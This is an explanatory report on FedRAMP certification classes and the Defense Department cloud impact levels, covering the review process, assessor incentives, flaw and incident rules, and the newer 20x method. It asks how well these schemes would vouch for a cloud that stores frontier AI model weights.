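# FedRAMP High and Defense Department Cloud Impact Levels: What They Assess and What They Would Show About a Cloud Holding Frontier AI Weights

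## What a government cloud authorization is

The US government's Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews commercial cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The Defense Department adds its own review for military data and approves each service at one of four impact levels (IL2, IL4, IL5 or IL6). Officials and vendors have long used "authorization" to mean the outcome of either review, and also the sign-off that every agency gives its own systems.

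### Why agencies share a review

A cloud provider rents out computing and software that run in its own data centers. Customers store their files there and use them over the internet. The Defense Department has bought such services since 2011 (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2023). An agency with its own server room can check the locks, question the administrators and read the logs. It can do little of this in a commercial cloud, which may fill dozens of buildings and serve thousands of other customers. Few agencies also employ people who could judge what they found.

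The government also could not afford to have every agency review each cloud service itself. FedRAMP (2026) wrote in a March notice that a full review under the older rules is expensive and slow, and that the program has never had the money or staff to do every review itself, so it spreads the work among agencies. Under the traditional arrangement, one agency sponsors a service and reviews it first, using tests by an independent assessor (a recognized private firm that the provider pays). Other agencies then reuse the file. About 660 services held FedRAMP's approval in July 2026. FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies* page says the purpose is to save agencies money, effort and time, and that the program is not an oversight or enforcement body. Inspectors general and other government auditors do that work.

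FedRAMP began in 2011 as an executive-branch program. Congress put it into law at the end of 2022 with the FedRAMP Authorization Act, and on July 25, 2024 the White House budget office replaced the program's founding policy with memorandum M-24-15. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* lists the memorandum's goals, which include certifying more services, increasing automation, and not pushing commercial providers into building separate clouds for the government. In 2025 the program started a new review method, 20x, which relies on automated evidence of security outcomes. The older method, Rev5, relies on written descriptions of each safeguard. New rules covering both came out on June 24, 2026, and FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets June 11, 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications.

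The 2026 rules also changed the term "FedRAMP authorization" to "FedRAMP certification" and renamed the Low, Moderate and High tiers Classes B, C and D. Documents from before June 2026 use the old names.

### How the government sorts information

The old names came from a federal standard, FIPS 199, under which an agency gives a system three ratings, for the harm that would follow if its information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. Each rating is low if the harm would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic, such as deaths or the loss of an agency's main function. Under a companion standard, FIPS 200, the system as a whole takes the highest of the three. A public page of emergency alerts can rate high although nothing on it is secret, because people could die if it went offline or carried a false warning. The ratings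 don't take into account who might attack the system or how skilled they are.

Even at the high rating, FedRAMP covers only systems that handle unclassified information. It excludes national security systems, a legal category that includes systems for intelligence work and for commanding military forces.

The Defense Department's impact levels start lower than FedRAMP High and extend to classified information. They sort data mainly by type. One important type is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy requires the government to protect. Salesforce's *DoD IL4* page gives export-controlled data and personal and health information as examples. There is no IL1, and the department folded IL3 into IL4, according to Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*. The same source says the highest level, IL6, covers information classified up to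 Secret. Neither FedRAMP nor the impact levels cover Top Secret data. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets out the department's security requirements for providers in its *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025).

| Tier before June 2026 | Name now | Information it is meant for |
|---|---|---|
| None (new in 2026) | FedRAMP Class A | Pilot projects of negligible or low risk |
| FedRAMP Low, including a lighter version for simple software (Li-SaaS) | FedRAMP Class B | Unclassified; loss would do limited harm |
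| FedRAMP Moderate | FedRAMP Class C | Unclassified; loss would do serious harm |
| FedRAMP High | FedRAMP Class D | Unclassified; loss would do severe or catastrophic harm |
| IL2 | IL2 | Public or non-critical military information |
| IL4 | IL4 | CUI |
| IL5 | IL5 | More sensitive CUI, mission-critical information, unclassified national security systems |
| IL6 | IL6 | Classified, up to Secret |

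In August 2019 DISA signed a blanket approval that let military users put data at IL2, the lowest Defense Department level, on any service with a FedRAMP Moderate authorization. The FedRAMP list is still changing. In November 2026 FedRAMP (2026) announced a pilot of a Class G, which grew out of a proposal for clouds that federal agencies run themselves. In December it proposed to end Li-SaaS.

FedRAMP stated in a February 2026 notice that a class reflects the scope of the assessment and the amount of information the provider hands over, not the overall security of the service. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, instead describes the classes as representing the level of security that a service must provide. The distinction is real but easy to overstate, since a Class D provider must answer for more safeguards than a Class B provider.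 An agency can infer from a Class D label that reviewers had more to examine, but not whether the service would withstand a particular attacker.

### Controls, boundaries and shared duties

Under Rev5, reviewers check a list of controls. A control is a single security requirement from SP 800-53, a catalogue published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. One control requires a system to limit how many times in a row a user may enter a wrong password within a set period. The catalogue leaves the number and the period blank, and whoever adopts the control fills them in. Other controls cover logging, encryption keys, staff screening and data center doors. Each FedRAMP tier has a fixed set of controls, called a baseline, and higher tiers have more controls.

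Every review also has an authorization boundary, which defines the systems, people and services it covers. A provider may sell commercial and government versions of a product, with only the government version inside the boundary. A recently launched feature may also fall outside it. FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization* guidance therefore tells agencies to confirm that they are buying the certified version and to check which features and third-party resources the certification covers. A certified service can depend on uncertified third-party resources, and since November 2026 FedRAMP's public listing has separated the resources behind each service into those with a certification and those without.

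The cloud provider and the customer divide security duties, an arrangement called shared responsibility. The provider guards the buildings, maintains the machines and fixes flaws in its software. The customer decides who gets an account, what each person may see and which data goes in. The division varies by product. FedRAMP describes a Department of Agriculture cloud platform that handles patching and administration for other agencies, while those agencies manage the applications they run on it.

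A customer can also lose the benefit of an approval by not setting up the service as the approval requires. Google's military approvals at IL2, IL4 and IL5 require customers to use Assured Workloads, a Google product that restricts where data is located and who can handle it, according to Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* page.

### Three decisions that share a name

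The 2022 Act defines a **FedRAMP certification** as a certification that a cloud service has completed FedRAMP's process, which produces a package of security information for agencies to read. In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP said that a certification under Rev5, the older method, reflects an assessment at one point in time, based mainly on filed paperwork. It described the package behind a High authorization as adequate for a high-impact decision "in many cases", and reserved "almost every case" for a proposed higher level, which it later dropped.

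The certification still carries legal weight, because agencies must presume that the package is adequate. FedRAMP (2026) bars them from demanding more security material from a certified provider unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies the program.

A **provisional authorization** (PA) is the Defense Department's approval of a cloud service at an impact level. DISA grants it through one of two routes, shown in its *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2024). The provider can build on an existing FedRAMP authorization, or it can bring an independent assessor's results for DISA to validate and meet ten general readiness requirements. The approval is provisional because it does not by itself put any military system into operation. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, tells military customers that its own PA is a reusable certification that shortens their assessment,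 but they must still assess and authorize the systems they build on it.

An **authorization to operate** (ATO) is one agency official's signed decision to accept the risk of using a system. The system belongs to the agency and includes its users, data and settings, with the cloud service as one component. FedRAMP warns agencies never to issue an ATO for a cloud service by itself. It also lets the official use a service in a system rated higher or lower than the service's class, if the evidence and the agency's own safeguards justify it.

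Mixing these up does harm. FedRAMP's January 2026 proposal reported that providers often took its authorization for permission to sell to any agency immediately, that federal employees believed they could use any "authorized" service without asking, and that some security officials accepted risks without opening the package because they believed someone else was watching. FedRAMP dropped the word "authorization" for its own finding to end that confusion, though the new label does not ensure that anyone reads the package.

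### One chatbot, three approvals

Suppose the Defense Relocation Office, an invented military agency, helps service members move house. It wants a chatbot that answers their questions from their case files, which include home addresses, children's schools and medical needs.

FedRAMP makes its decision first, without the office's involvement. Months earlier, the chatbot's vendor hired an independent assessor, found a sponsor in another agency and obtained a Class C certification. The office reads the package and learns that the certification covers the text chatbot and the storage behind it. A new voice feature is outside the boundary, so the office leaves it switched off.

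The case files contain controlled unclassified information (CUI), so the office also needs a service with a provisional authorization (PA) at Impact Level 4 (IL4); IL2 is not enough. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) has already checked the vendor's assessment against the department's extra requirements and granted the PA, which the office can rely on. A civilian agency buying the same chatbot would not need a PA.

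The office prepares the ATO itself. Its staff write down what the chatbot is for, which data it may access and what it must never do. They define the system to include the office's accounts, case database and employees as well as the rented chatbot, and they rate it as moderate. They follow the vendor's configuration guide to connect the office's login system, send the chatbot's logs to the office's security team and limit how long the chatbot keeps conversations, and they test all of this. They also check their biggest worry, whether the chatbot will show one family's file to another. The authorizing official reads the results, accepts the remaining risk and signs, on condition that no one uses the chatbot to decide medical claims. The office sends FedRAMP a copy of the letter. From then on, it reads the vendor's quarterly reports to check whether the service has changed in a way that would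 have altered the decision.

If a clerk later gives every user access to every file, the certification and the PA remain valid, because FedRAMP and DISA never examined the clerk's settings. Even careful settings may do little to protect the office's files if an intruder gets into the vendor's administrative systems. Carroll (2026), in *Outpaced*, a policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reports complaints that the ATO process is slow and duplicative, which are roughly the problems FedRAMP was meant to fix.

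### Why apply this to AI models

The vendor's side of the boundary also holds the model weights, which the office never handles. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary hard drive. Someone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's monitoring or usage limits and retrain it to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

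Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI models, keep their weights in large data centers, often rented from the same companies that serve the government. Someone choosing among those clouds would want outside evidence of security, and FedRAMP High (now Class D) and the impact levels are already available. They have published requirements and testing by outside firms, and at IL6 they cover secrets that foreign intelligence services want. This is why some people propose using them to judge whether a cloud is secure enough for weights, instead of relying on each company's account of its own security or waiting for a new scheme.

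FedRAMP's tiers correspond only loosely to the security levels that RAND, a research organization, published for AI weights in 2024. RAND bases its levels, which run from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5 (SL5), on the attacker that a developer must be able to stop. SL5 is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the most capable states. FedRAMP bases its tiers on the harm that a loss of government information would do, so the relocation office rated its system by its case files and did not consider the value of the vendor's model. The 2026 rules on reporting incidents also focus on government information. As Davis Wright Tremaine quotes them, a provider must report an incident that affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of "federal customer data". On that wording, a thief who copied the chatbot's weights and left the case files alone might not have caused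 a reportable incident.

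## How a service earns FedRAMP High, and who assesses it

As of December 2026, a cloud provider can reach Class D (formerly High) only through Rev5, the older review method, and only if a federal agency sponsors it. The provider gets a public listing, finds its sponsor, defines the authorization boundary, writes the package and hires an independent assessor to test the service. The sponsor then signs an authorization to operate (ATO), and FedRAMP reviews the package last.

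### The agency path and the program path

FedRAMP's *Choosing a Certification Path* describes two paths to certification. The agency path is the traditional one and requires a sponsor. On the program path, FedRAMP certifies the service directly, without a sponsor. Rev5 applicants for Class D must take the agency path.

The program path is mostly for 20x, the newer method, which FedRAMP plans to open to Class D in 2027. FedRAMP's September 2026 proposal, *RFC-0033 20x Phase 4 Development Tracks for 20x Class D*, would limit the pilot to ten services. The early phases of 20x covered only services running on infrastructure already certified under Rev5. Companies that operate their own data centers, including the largest cloud providers, still depend on a sponsor.

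FedRAMP advises agencies, in most cases, to steer providers toward 20x instead of starting a new Rev5 sponsorship, but 20x does not yet offer Class D. FedRAMP also tells agencies with a serious sponsorship under way to finish it before applications close in June 2027. Existing Rev5 certifications are due to end on December 31, 2028, according to *Time for a Change* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring.

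Until 2024, a service could also go through the Joint Authorization Board (JAB), made up of the chief information officers of the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration. The board reviewed selected services and gave them a provisional authorization that agencies could build on. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* described both the board's process and the agency process, and older documents still mention "JAB authorizations". The 2022 FedRAMP Authorization Act replaced the JAB with a FedRAMP Board whose main job is to guide the program.

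### Getting listed and finding a sponsor

Before applying, a provider must be listed in FedRAMP's Marketplace, the public catalog of services that hold or seek a certification. FedRAMP's *Marketplace Listing* (2026) requires the provider to file a request form, publish information about the service and show that agencies will use it, either directly or as a component of another product. The provider must then report its progress at least every quarter. If it hasn't scheduled an assessment within two years, FedRAMP removes the listing until it does.

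FedRAMP won't list a service that private companies would use only to satisfy another security scheme. Under that rule, a data center that an AI developer built solely to hold its own weights could not enter the process.

The sponsor is usually an agency that wants to use the service. No agency has to sponsor one, and Schellman's *The New FedRAMP Era is Here* (2026) calls the need for a sponsor historically one of the biggest barriers to selling to the government. Schellman is an assessment firm and earns money from providers that apply. The sponsor may have more work than later agencies because it reads the package first and has to resolve whatever is unclear or wrong in it. FedRAMP stresses that the sponsor accepts risk only for itself.

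FedRAMP marked the instructions that sponsors use as legacy material in June 2026, but tells sponsors to keep using them. It warns that some providers and assessors may not understand why an agency is asking for extra documents. The steps below therefore combine the legacy process with the June 2026 rules.

Preparation ends with a kickoff meeting of the agency, the provider and the assessor. They review the boundary, the data flows, the security gaps the provider already knows about, and how the agency will reach its decision.

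### Drawing the boundary and writing the package

The provider draws the authorization boundary. Its engineers produce one diagram of the systems inside and another of how data moves between them and the outside. They have an incentive to keep the boundary small, since everything inside needs evidence. FedRAMP's *Authorization* page allows for components that the service needs to run but the provider has left outside the tested boundary, as long as the sponsor explicitly accepts the risk of each one. Readers of a finished package should look for these exceptions early, because an intruder can use an untested component as easily as a tested one.

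The provider then writes the package. FedRAMP (2026) requires at least an overview of the service, a Security Decision Record, and a real or sample copy of the periodic report that customers will receive. The Security Decision Record explains how the provider meets each applicable rule and control. According to Schellman, it must exist both as human-readable text and as JSON, a format that software can process.

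The record for a Rev5 Class D service must cover the 409 controls on the list that FedRAMP (2026) published in June. That total separately counts control enhancements, which are numbered additions to basic controls. For example, SC-7 covers the protection of network boundaries, and SC-7(10) adds a requirement about stolen data. Access control is the largest family, with 50 entries. Contingency planning, which covers backups and disaster recovery, has 35, the same number as the family that covers networks and encryption. The High tier was designed for systems whose failure could kill people, so much of the work concerns keeping the service running and has little to do with keeping secrets.

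The provider also fills in the controls' blanks, following FedRAMP's guidance, and records its choices.

A sponsor may still want the older set of documents as well. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* instructs the provider and the assessor to meet both the sponsor's expectations and FedRAMP's if the two conflict.

| Older document, for the sponsor | Who writes it | What it contains | What replaces it for FedRAMP |
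|---|---|---|---|
| System Security Plan | Provider | The system, its boundary and how it meets each control | Package overview and Security Decision Record |
| Security Assessment Plan | Assessor | What the assessor will test, and how | No separate document |
| Security Assessment Report | Assessor | Results, remaining risks and a recommendation | Assessor's summaries inside the overview and the record |
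| Plan of Action and Milestones | Provider | Unresolved findings, with planned fixes and dates | Regular vulnerability reports |

Outside consultants may help write the package, but only the provider may submit the application. FedRAMP used to let assessors apply on a provider's behalf, but found that this made it unclear who was responsible for the contents. The provider is now responsible for everything in the package, including what others wrote.

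The June rules also require the provider to have checked within the previous 7 days that the package matches the running service, and the assessor to have completed its assessment within the previous 3 months. If the assessment is older than 3 months, the assessor need only review what has changed since, but after 9 months it must start again. So if the sponsoring agency takes four months to sign its ATO, the provider must bring the assessor back before it can apply.

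Rev5 applicants have been allowed to use the new rules since July 4, 2026, and must use them from January 1, 2027. Every service that held FedRAMP High when the rules came out had earned it under the older practice.

### What an assessor does

The assessor begins with a plan, which the sponsor should ideally approve before testing starts. The provider makes no changes to the service during the tests, so that the results describe one known version.

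FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) divides the testing into verification, which checks that the provider has built what it described, and validation, which checks that what it built works. If a provider writes that firewalls block unwanted traffic, the assessor verifies that the firewall rules exist and then validates that they stop the traffic. Assessors must examine the technology itself, including program code where appropriate, and may not rely on documents or screenshots alone.

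The assessor still reads the documents first, to learn what to look for. The assessor then inspects settings and event records, watches staff carry out live procedures, and interviews engineers about why they designed the system as they did and how it might fail. FedRAMP expects assessors to test the engineers' explanations, not just record them.

Large clouds run many thousands of nearly identical machines, so the assessor may examine a sample of them. The provider has to document and explain the sampling. Sampling is reasonable when software configures every machine the same way, but it can easily miss one old server that somebody set up by hand.

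The assessor also checks the results of vulnerability scans, in which software probes machines for known flaws. The Class D controls require penetration tests, in which independent testers try to break in. They separately require red team exercises, in which testers imitate an adversary's attempt to compromise the organization.

Under its 2026 rules, FedRAMP tells assessors not to enforce "ghost rules", its name for requirements that aren't written anywhere on its website. This protects providers from arbitrary demands. But an assessor who finds a danger that the written rules don't cover can describe it as a risk to customers and has no grounds to fail the service over it.

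At the end, the assessor writes up what it examined, what evidence it relied on, and what failed or remains in dispute. On the agency path, it also recommends for or against certification. The provider puts the results into the package, and the assessor checks that nobody has changed their meaning.

### One control from text to finding

SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration", is a natural control to follow because stealing model weights is exfiltration, the unauthorized removal of information from a system. SP 800-53 requires an organization to prevent the exfiltration of information and to run exfiltration tests at a frequency it sets. The text does not define success or specify an attacker. Related controls on the Class D list provide part of the method. One blocks all network traffic that has not been expressly allowed, and another calls for analyzing traffic for hidden exfiltration.

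Tidewater Archive, an invented company, stores court files for federal agencies. Its Security Decision Record states that the storage servers have no direct route to the internet and that all outgoing traffic passes through a relay, which blocks any destination not on an approved list. Software raises an alert if an account sends out more than 50 gigabytes in an hour. Every six months, Tidewater's staff try to smuggle out dummy files.

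The assessor first compares the code that configures the network with the settings on 40 of the company's 2,000 storage servers and finds that they match. She then asks for the records of the last two smuggling tests. There is only one record because the spring test never took place, and she reports the missed test as a finding.

For validation, a penetration tester gets an ordinary administrator's account and puts 200 gigabytes of dummy court files on a storage server. He tries to connect directly to the internet and fails, and the relay blocks an upload to an address that isn't on the list. But the list includes a public file-hosting site from which Tidewater downloads software updates. Anyone can open an account there, so he opens one and uploads the files at 5 gigabytes an hour. The upload finishes after 40 hours without setting off an alert.

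The assessor reports that the measures exist largely as described but don't prevent exfiltration. Tidewater narrows the rule so that its servers can reach only its own account on the hosting site, adds an alert for the total data sent over a week, and runs the smuggling test it had missed. The tester repeats the upload, which now fails. The final report lists both findings as corrected. If Tidewater had needed longer, it could have entered the weakness in its plan of action with a repair date, and the agency could still have signed the ATO.

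Because SC-7(10) had a negative finding, Tidewater must include it in the next assessment. If it had passed, an independent assessor might not have tested it again for three years. At Class D, FedRAMP requires assessors to test about 100 of the 409 controls every year, and SC-7(10) is not one of them, although FedRAMP recommends testing all 409 each time.

The result also depended heavily on the tester. A less patient tester might have stopped when the relay refused the first address, and the service would have passed. An agency reading the report should therefore give more weight to what the tester tried, and for how long, than to the word "satisfied" beside the control.

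### The agency's decision and FedRAMP's review

The sponsoring agency's staff receive the final report and the provider's repair plan at least two weeks before a debrief. There, the assessor presents the results, the provider explains how it will deal with the remaining risks, and the agency asks questions.

The agency can delay the process at this point. Its reviewers may find that the provider's description of a control differs from what the assessor saw, that a weakness in the report is missing from the repair plan, or that the testing has a gap. FedRAMP's examples of gaps are an assessor who didn't check whether federal data was encrypted and one who never tested a component the service needs. Before signing, the agency can have the assessor run more tests or ask the provider to fix a problem.

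When the agency's authorizing official accepts the remaining risk, the official signs the ATO letter and the agency sends it to FedRAMP. The June rules still require this letter to cover the cloud service itself, even though FedRAMP warns against authorizing a cloud service on its own.

The provider then applies to FedRAMP, whose reviewers take packages in the order they arrive. FedRAMP's legacy instructions call this step a "cursory review". The reviewers check that the package is complete and that every weakness appears consistently across the documents. They can ask for clarification or require the provider to close a technical gap first. If satisfied, they recommend approval to FedRAMP's leadership, often with a list of actions the provider or assessor must take afterwards.

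FedRAMP does not repeat the tests at this stage. On the agency path, the government relies mainly on reports from the assessor and the provider for its knowledge of the running system. FedRAMP tells assessors that its own reviewers will scrutinize their work for use across the government on the program path, but that their main audience on the agency path is the sponsor. The most demanding tier of Rev5 is available only on the agency path, where FedRAMP's own review is lighter, so the value of a Class D label depends heavily on how careful the sponsor is.

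### How assessors are accredited and paid

FedRAMP's founding memorandum of 2011 called for assessments by "third-party assessment organizations", or 3PAOs. The 2022 Act instead made FedRAMP itself responsible for assessing services and allowed it to use independent firms to check the material that providers submit. FedRAMP says it now calls these firms independent assessment services because of this change. FedRAMP can also carry out an assessment itself, but it says this is extremely rare.

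To do this work, a firm needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private body that checks whether inspection and testing organizations are competent. Under FedRAMP's recognition rules (2026), A2LA examines each firm every year and reassesses it fully every two years. A firm has 75 days to correct any problems A2LA finds. If it takes longer, FedRAMP publicly marks it as "In Remediation" and the firm must submit a plan to fix them. If the accreditation lapses, FedRAMP withdraws recognition immediately.

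Each assessment team must include people with specified qualifications, and FedRAMP treats work by anyone unqualified as invalid. Assessment firms must report foreign ownership or influence every year, and any change in foreign ownership or control within 48 hours. They must also complete at least two assessments every two years. FedRAMP added this requirement in 2026 to address firms that held recognition without doing assessments.

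The provider chooses and pays its assessor. A certified service needs an independent assessment every year, so one provider can bring an assessor years of income. An assessor that writes a harsh report risks losing that client to a more lenient competitor, which gives it a reason to settle doubtful points in the provider's favor. Financial auditors face the same pressure because the companies they audit pay them. This incentive doesn't show that any particular report is wrong.

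FedRAMP tries to counter this by barring a firm that has advised a provider on a service from assessing that service for two years. The rules also require that a provider's demands not influence the assessment. If a firm performs poorly, FedRAMP can demand a corrective plan or revoke the firm's recognition, and a second revocation is permanent.

These safeguards protect better against incompetence and open conflicts of interest than against an assessor's wish to keep a client. The recognition rules let the provider choose its assessor. The waiting period applies only to the same service, so a firm may advise a company on one product while assessing another. An assessor may also give advice during the assessment, as long as this doesn't compromise its objectivity. For example, FedRAMP says an assessor may not tell a provider that it will pass if it builds something in a particular way.

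On the agency path, according to FedRAMP, agency officials in most cases still rely on the assessor to oversee the assessment on their behalf and make a complete recommendation. The provider is therefore paying the firm that its first government customer depends on for advice. A sponsor with its own security engineers can question that advice, but a small agency may have nobody who can. Later reviews don't reliably make up for a weak assessment either. *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft’s Cloud Was “a Pile of Shit”* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reported breakdowns at every stage of the review of one large Microsoft government cloud.

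## What is checked after approval, and the move to automated evidence

After certification, a provider must keep looking for and fixing flaws in its service, report every three months, announce major changes and incidents, and bring an assessor back every year. FedRAMP renamed this work from "continuous monitoring" to "ongoing certification" because most people in the field had come to treat the old name as a synonym for vulnerability scans. Most Rev5 providers ran those scans monthly, which FedRAMP (2026) called insufficient in a June notice.

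The notice followed an order from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which sets security rules for civilian agencies. CISA told agencies to decide how fast to fix a flaw based on how exposed it is, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it would give them. FedRAMP had planned to make its own new rules on flaws mandatory in June 2027, but moved the date up to December 7, 2026, for every certified service.

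### Finding and fixing flaws

Under the new rules in FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), providers must find and correct out-of-date statements in the Security Decision Record, which count as vulnerabilities just as software bugs do.

FedRAMP recommends that a Class D (formerly High) provider make daily checks of a sample of its similar machines, weekly checks of anything whose settings tend to drift from their intended state, and monthly checks of everything else. A Rev5 Class D service is only required to check its machines every month and everything else, such as procedures, every three months.

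The provider rates each flaw itself, and FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) says a Class D provider should do so within two days. The provider judges whether an attacker could realistically exploit the flaw and whether anything sent from the internet could reach it, even indirectly. It also estimates the harm to agencies on a scale from N0 to N5. A "debilitating" effect stops most users from working or compromises most of the agency data in the service. A "disruptive" effect interrupts many users for less than a day or compromises large amounts of data.

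| Rating | Likely effect on agencies | Exploitable and reachable from the internet | Exploitable but not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | Debilitating for more than one | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | Debilitating for one, or disruptive for several | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | Disruptive for one | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | Narrow | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

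These Class D limits start when the provider finishes rating the flaw. Within that time, the provider can either repair the flaw or lower its rating, for example by adding a filter that blocks the attack. If it lowers the rating, the longer limit for the new rating applies.

On this scale, a flaw in a service with only one agency customer can never rate N5, however bad it is. Flaws rated N0 or N1 have no repair deadline, and the provider fixes them when it thinks necessary. A flaw that exposed a vendor's model weights but no agency data could get one of these low ratings.

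The limits in the table are also recommendations. In its June notice, FedRAMP described a similarly worded rule, on flaws that attackers are known to be using, as binding unless the provider has valid technical reasons not to follow it. A provider that misses a limit must explain the delay in its monthly report. If it hasn't fully dealt with a flaw within 192 days, it must list the flaw as "accepted" and say why.

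This gives a provider under pressure a reason to rate flaws leniently. FedRAMP warns that reckless or deliberate misrating will count against a provider's certification. But it advises agencies, in most cases, to read only about overdue and accepted flaws rated N3 or above. If a provider rates a serious flaw N2, the mistake may go unnoticed because nobody outside the provider reads about it.

### Reports, changes and incidents

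Every three months the provider sends its customers and FedRAMP an Ongoing Certification Report. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) lists its contents, which include accepted vulnerabilities, major changes, planned changes to the certification material, and every agency that uses the product directly. The provider must also describe any reportable incidents and what it learned from them, or attest that there were none.

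Significant changes fall into three groups, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Routine changes, such as regular patching, need no notice. "Adaptive" changes bring no substantial new risk, and the provider reports them within 10 business days of finishing. "Transformative" changes could alter an agency's decision to accept the risk. The provider gives notice of these 30 business days before starting, sends final plans 10 business days before, and reports again after finishing and after checking the result. FedRAMP encourages providers to have an assessor review a transformative change in advance but doesn't require it. As with flaws, the provider decides which group a change belongs in.

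The incident rules apply when agency data has lost, or probably has lost, its confidentiality or integrity. Until 2026, providers had one hour to report any incident, though FedRAMP says most weren't properly following its procedures. In April 2026 it proposed deadlines that depend on severity, using the same N ratings. The final version is stricter for N3 and N4 incidents. The draft figures below come from Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment on Overhaul to Incident Communications Procedures* and the final ones from FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication*.

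| Class D incident | First report, draft | First report, final | Updates | Final report, after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |
| N4 | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |
| N3 | 1 hour | 15 minutes | Every 3 hours | 3 hours |
| N2 | 1 hour | 1 hour | Every 6 hours | 6 hours |
| N1 | 1 hour | 1 hour | Every 24 hours | 24 hours |

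A provider that doesn't rate an incident must treat it as N5. Existing Rev5 services have to follow these rules from January 1, 2027, with a grace period until June 1.

The fifteen-minute clock starts only when the provider has concluded that the incident is reportable. FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome of RFC-0031 Updated Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) acknowledges that hours or days may have passed by then. The rules call for "prompt" evaluation, but according to the same notice, a provider that regularly waits days before evaluating incidents doesn't violate the procedures, so an agency could learn of a theft several days late from a provider that had met every deadline. FedRAMP expects agencies to reconsider using a provider that regularly waits that long.

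Providers also no longer report these incidents to CISA. FedRAMP leaves that to the affected agencies, since they know how sensitive the data was.

### How a service loses its certification

If a provider doesn't know the incident rules or hasn't put proper procedures in place, FedRAMP asks for a corrective action plan and allows three months to carry it out. After that it can revoke the certification. Never reporting anything can prompt FedRAMP to look into a provider.

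A provider that isn't following FedRAMP's rules on flaws by December 7, 2026 can keep its certification under a corrective action plan, which FedRAMP will announce to all agencies. That option ends on March 7, 2027, when FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service still not following the rules. The last grace periods for other parts of the 2026 rules expire on February 1, 2028, according to Crowell & Moring.

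It will be harder to revoke the certification of a cloud that much of the government depends on. FedRAMP warns providers that cancelling a certification has "severe negative consequences" for their agency customers, and revoking one would presumably hurt them too.

### How 20x works

FedRAMP's newer method, 20x, starts from Key Security Indicators, each a sentence describing a security outcome that the provider has to maintain. FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) lists more than 40, most with related controls from SP 800-53. One of the shortest requires the provider to log and monitor changes to the service.

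The provider first identifies everything in its service that is likely to handle agency data or affect that data's security. It then decides how the service will achieve each indicator's outcome and writes automated checks to show that it does. Class C requires at least two automated methods per indicator, and Class D will require four. A typical check is a small program that compares the settings of running machines with what they should be.

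Under Rev5, an engineer might write a paragraph saying that the company logs every change, while under 20x a program might report that 1,998 of 2,000 servers sent change logs that morning and list the two that didn't. A Class C provider must repeat its machine checks at least every three days. An agency's software can read the JSON version of the provider's Security Decision Record.

The assessor then has to decide whether the checks can be trusted. For the change-log program, an assessor would want to know whether it covers every server, what result counts as a failure, and whether it reports a failure when somebody switches off logging. All the indicators must be independently assessed every year. For a first certification, FedRAMP itself then reviews the package, without a sponsor.

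### One requirement under both methods

SC-7(10), the control on preventing exfiltration, has no exact counterpart in 20x. The closest indicator, "Restricting Network Traffic", requires the provider to keep reviewing its machines to make sure their settings appropriately limit traffic in and out. FedRAMP added SC-7(10) to that indicator's list of related controls in October 2026.

| | Rev5 Class D, SC-7(10) | 20x Class C, Restricting Network Traffic |
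|---|---|---|
| What it requires | Prevent exfiltration and run exfiltration tests | Keep reviewing machines so that their settings limit traffic |
| What the provider decides | The measures and how often to test | The measures and at least two automated methods |
| Provider's minimum checks | Machines monthly; exfiltration tests at its chosen interval | Machines every 3 days |
| Independent assessment | At least every 3 years, sooner after a finding | Every year |

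At Tidewater Archive, the invented company whose approved-site list let a tester upload dummy court files, the assessor compared 40 of 2,000 servers with the code that configures them. Under 20x, Tidewater could have a program compare all 2,000 every three days, so it would quickly find a server that somebody had set up by hand. A second program could try to reach a forbidden address and confirm that the relay blocks the attempt.

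Both checks would pass while the public file-hosting site stayed on the approved list, because Tidewater's engineers had chosen to allow it and the programs would only confirm that the servers matched that choice. To catch the mistake, someone would have to think of uploading a file to an approved address. Automated evidence is much better than an occasional sample at showing that a known safeguard is in place everywhere, but it still takes a skilled tester to find out whether the safeguard is the right one. The Rev5 control at least requires the provider to test for exfiltration, while the wording of the 20x indicator doesn't.

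### From pilots to full certifications

FedRAMP tested 20x in two pilots. Phase 1 accepted packages from May 30 to August 19, 2025, at what was then the Low tier. FedRAMP (2025) counted 26 participating services, more than the old Joint Authorization Board had processed in its last four years. The comparison overstates the pilot's success, because the participants were making a first attempt at the least demanding tier.

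Phase 2 moved up to the Moderate tier and ran from November 18, 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) reported 14 qualifying submissions. Three services received pilot authorizations on March 6, and six more had them by April 27. FedRAMP also planned to assess three AI services it had prioritized itself, which FedRAMP (2025) described as a first.

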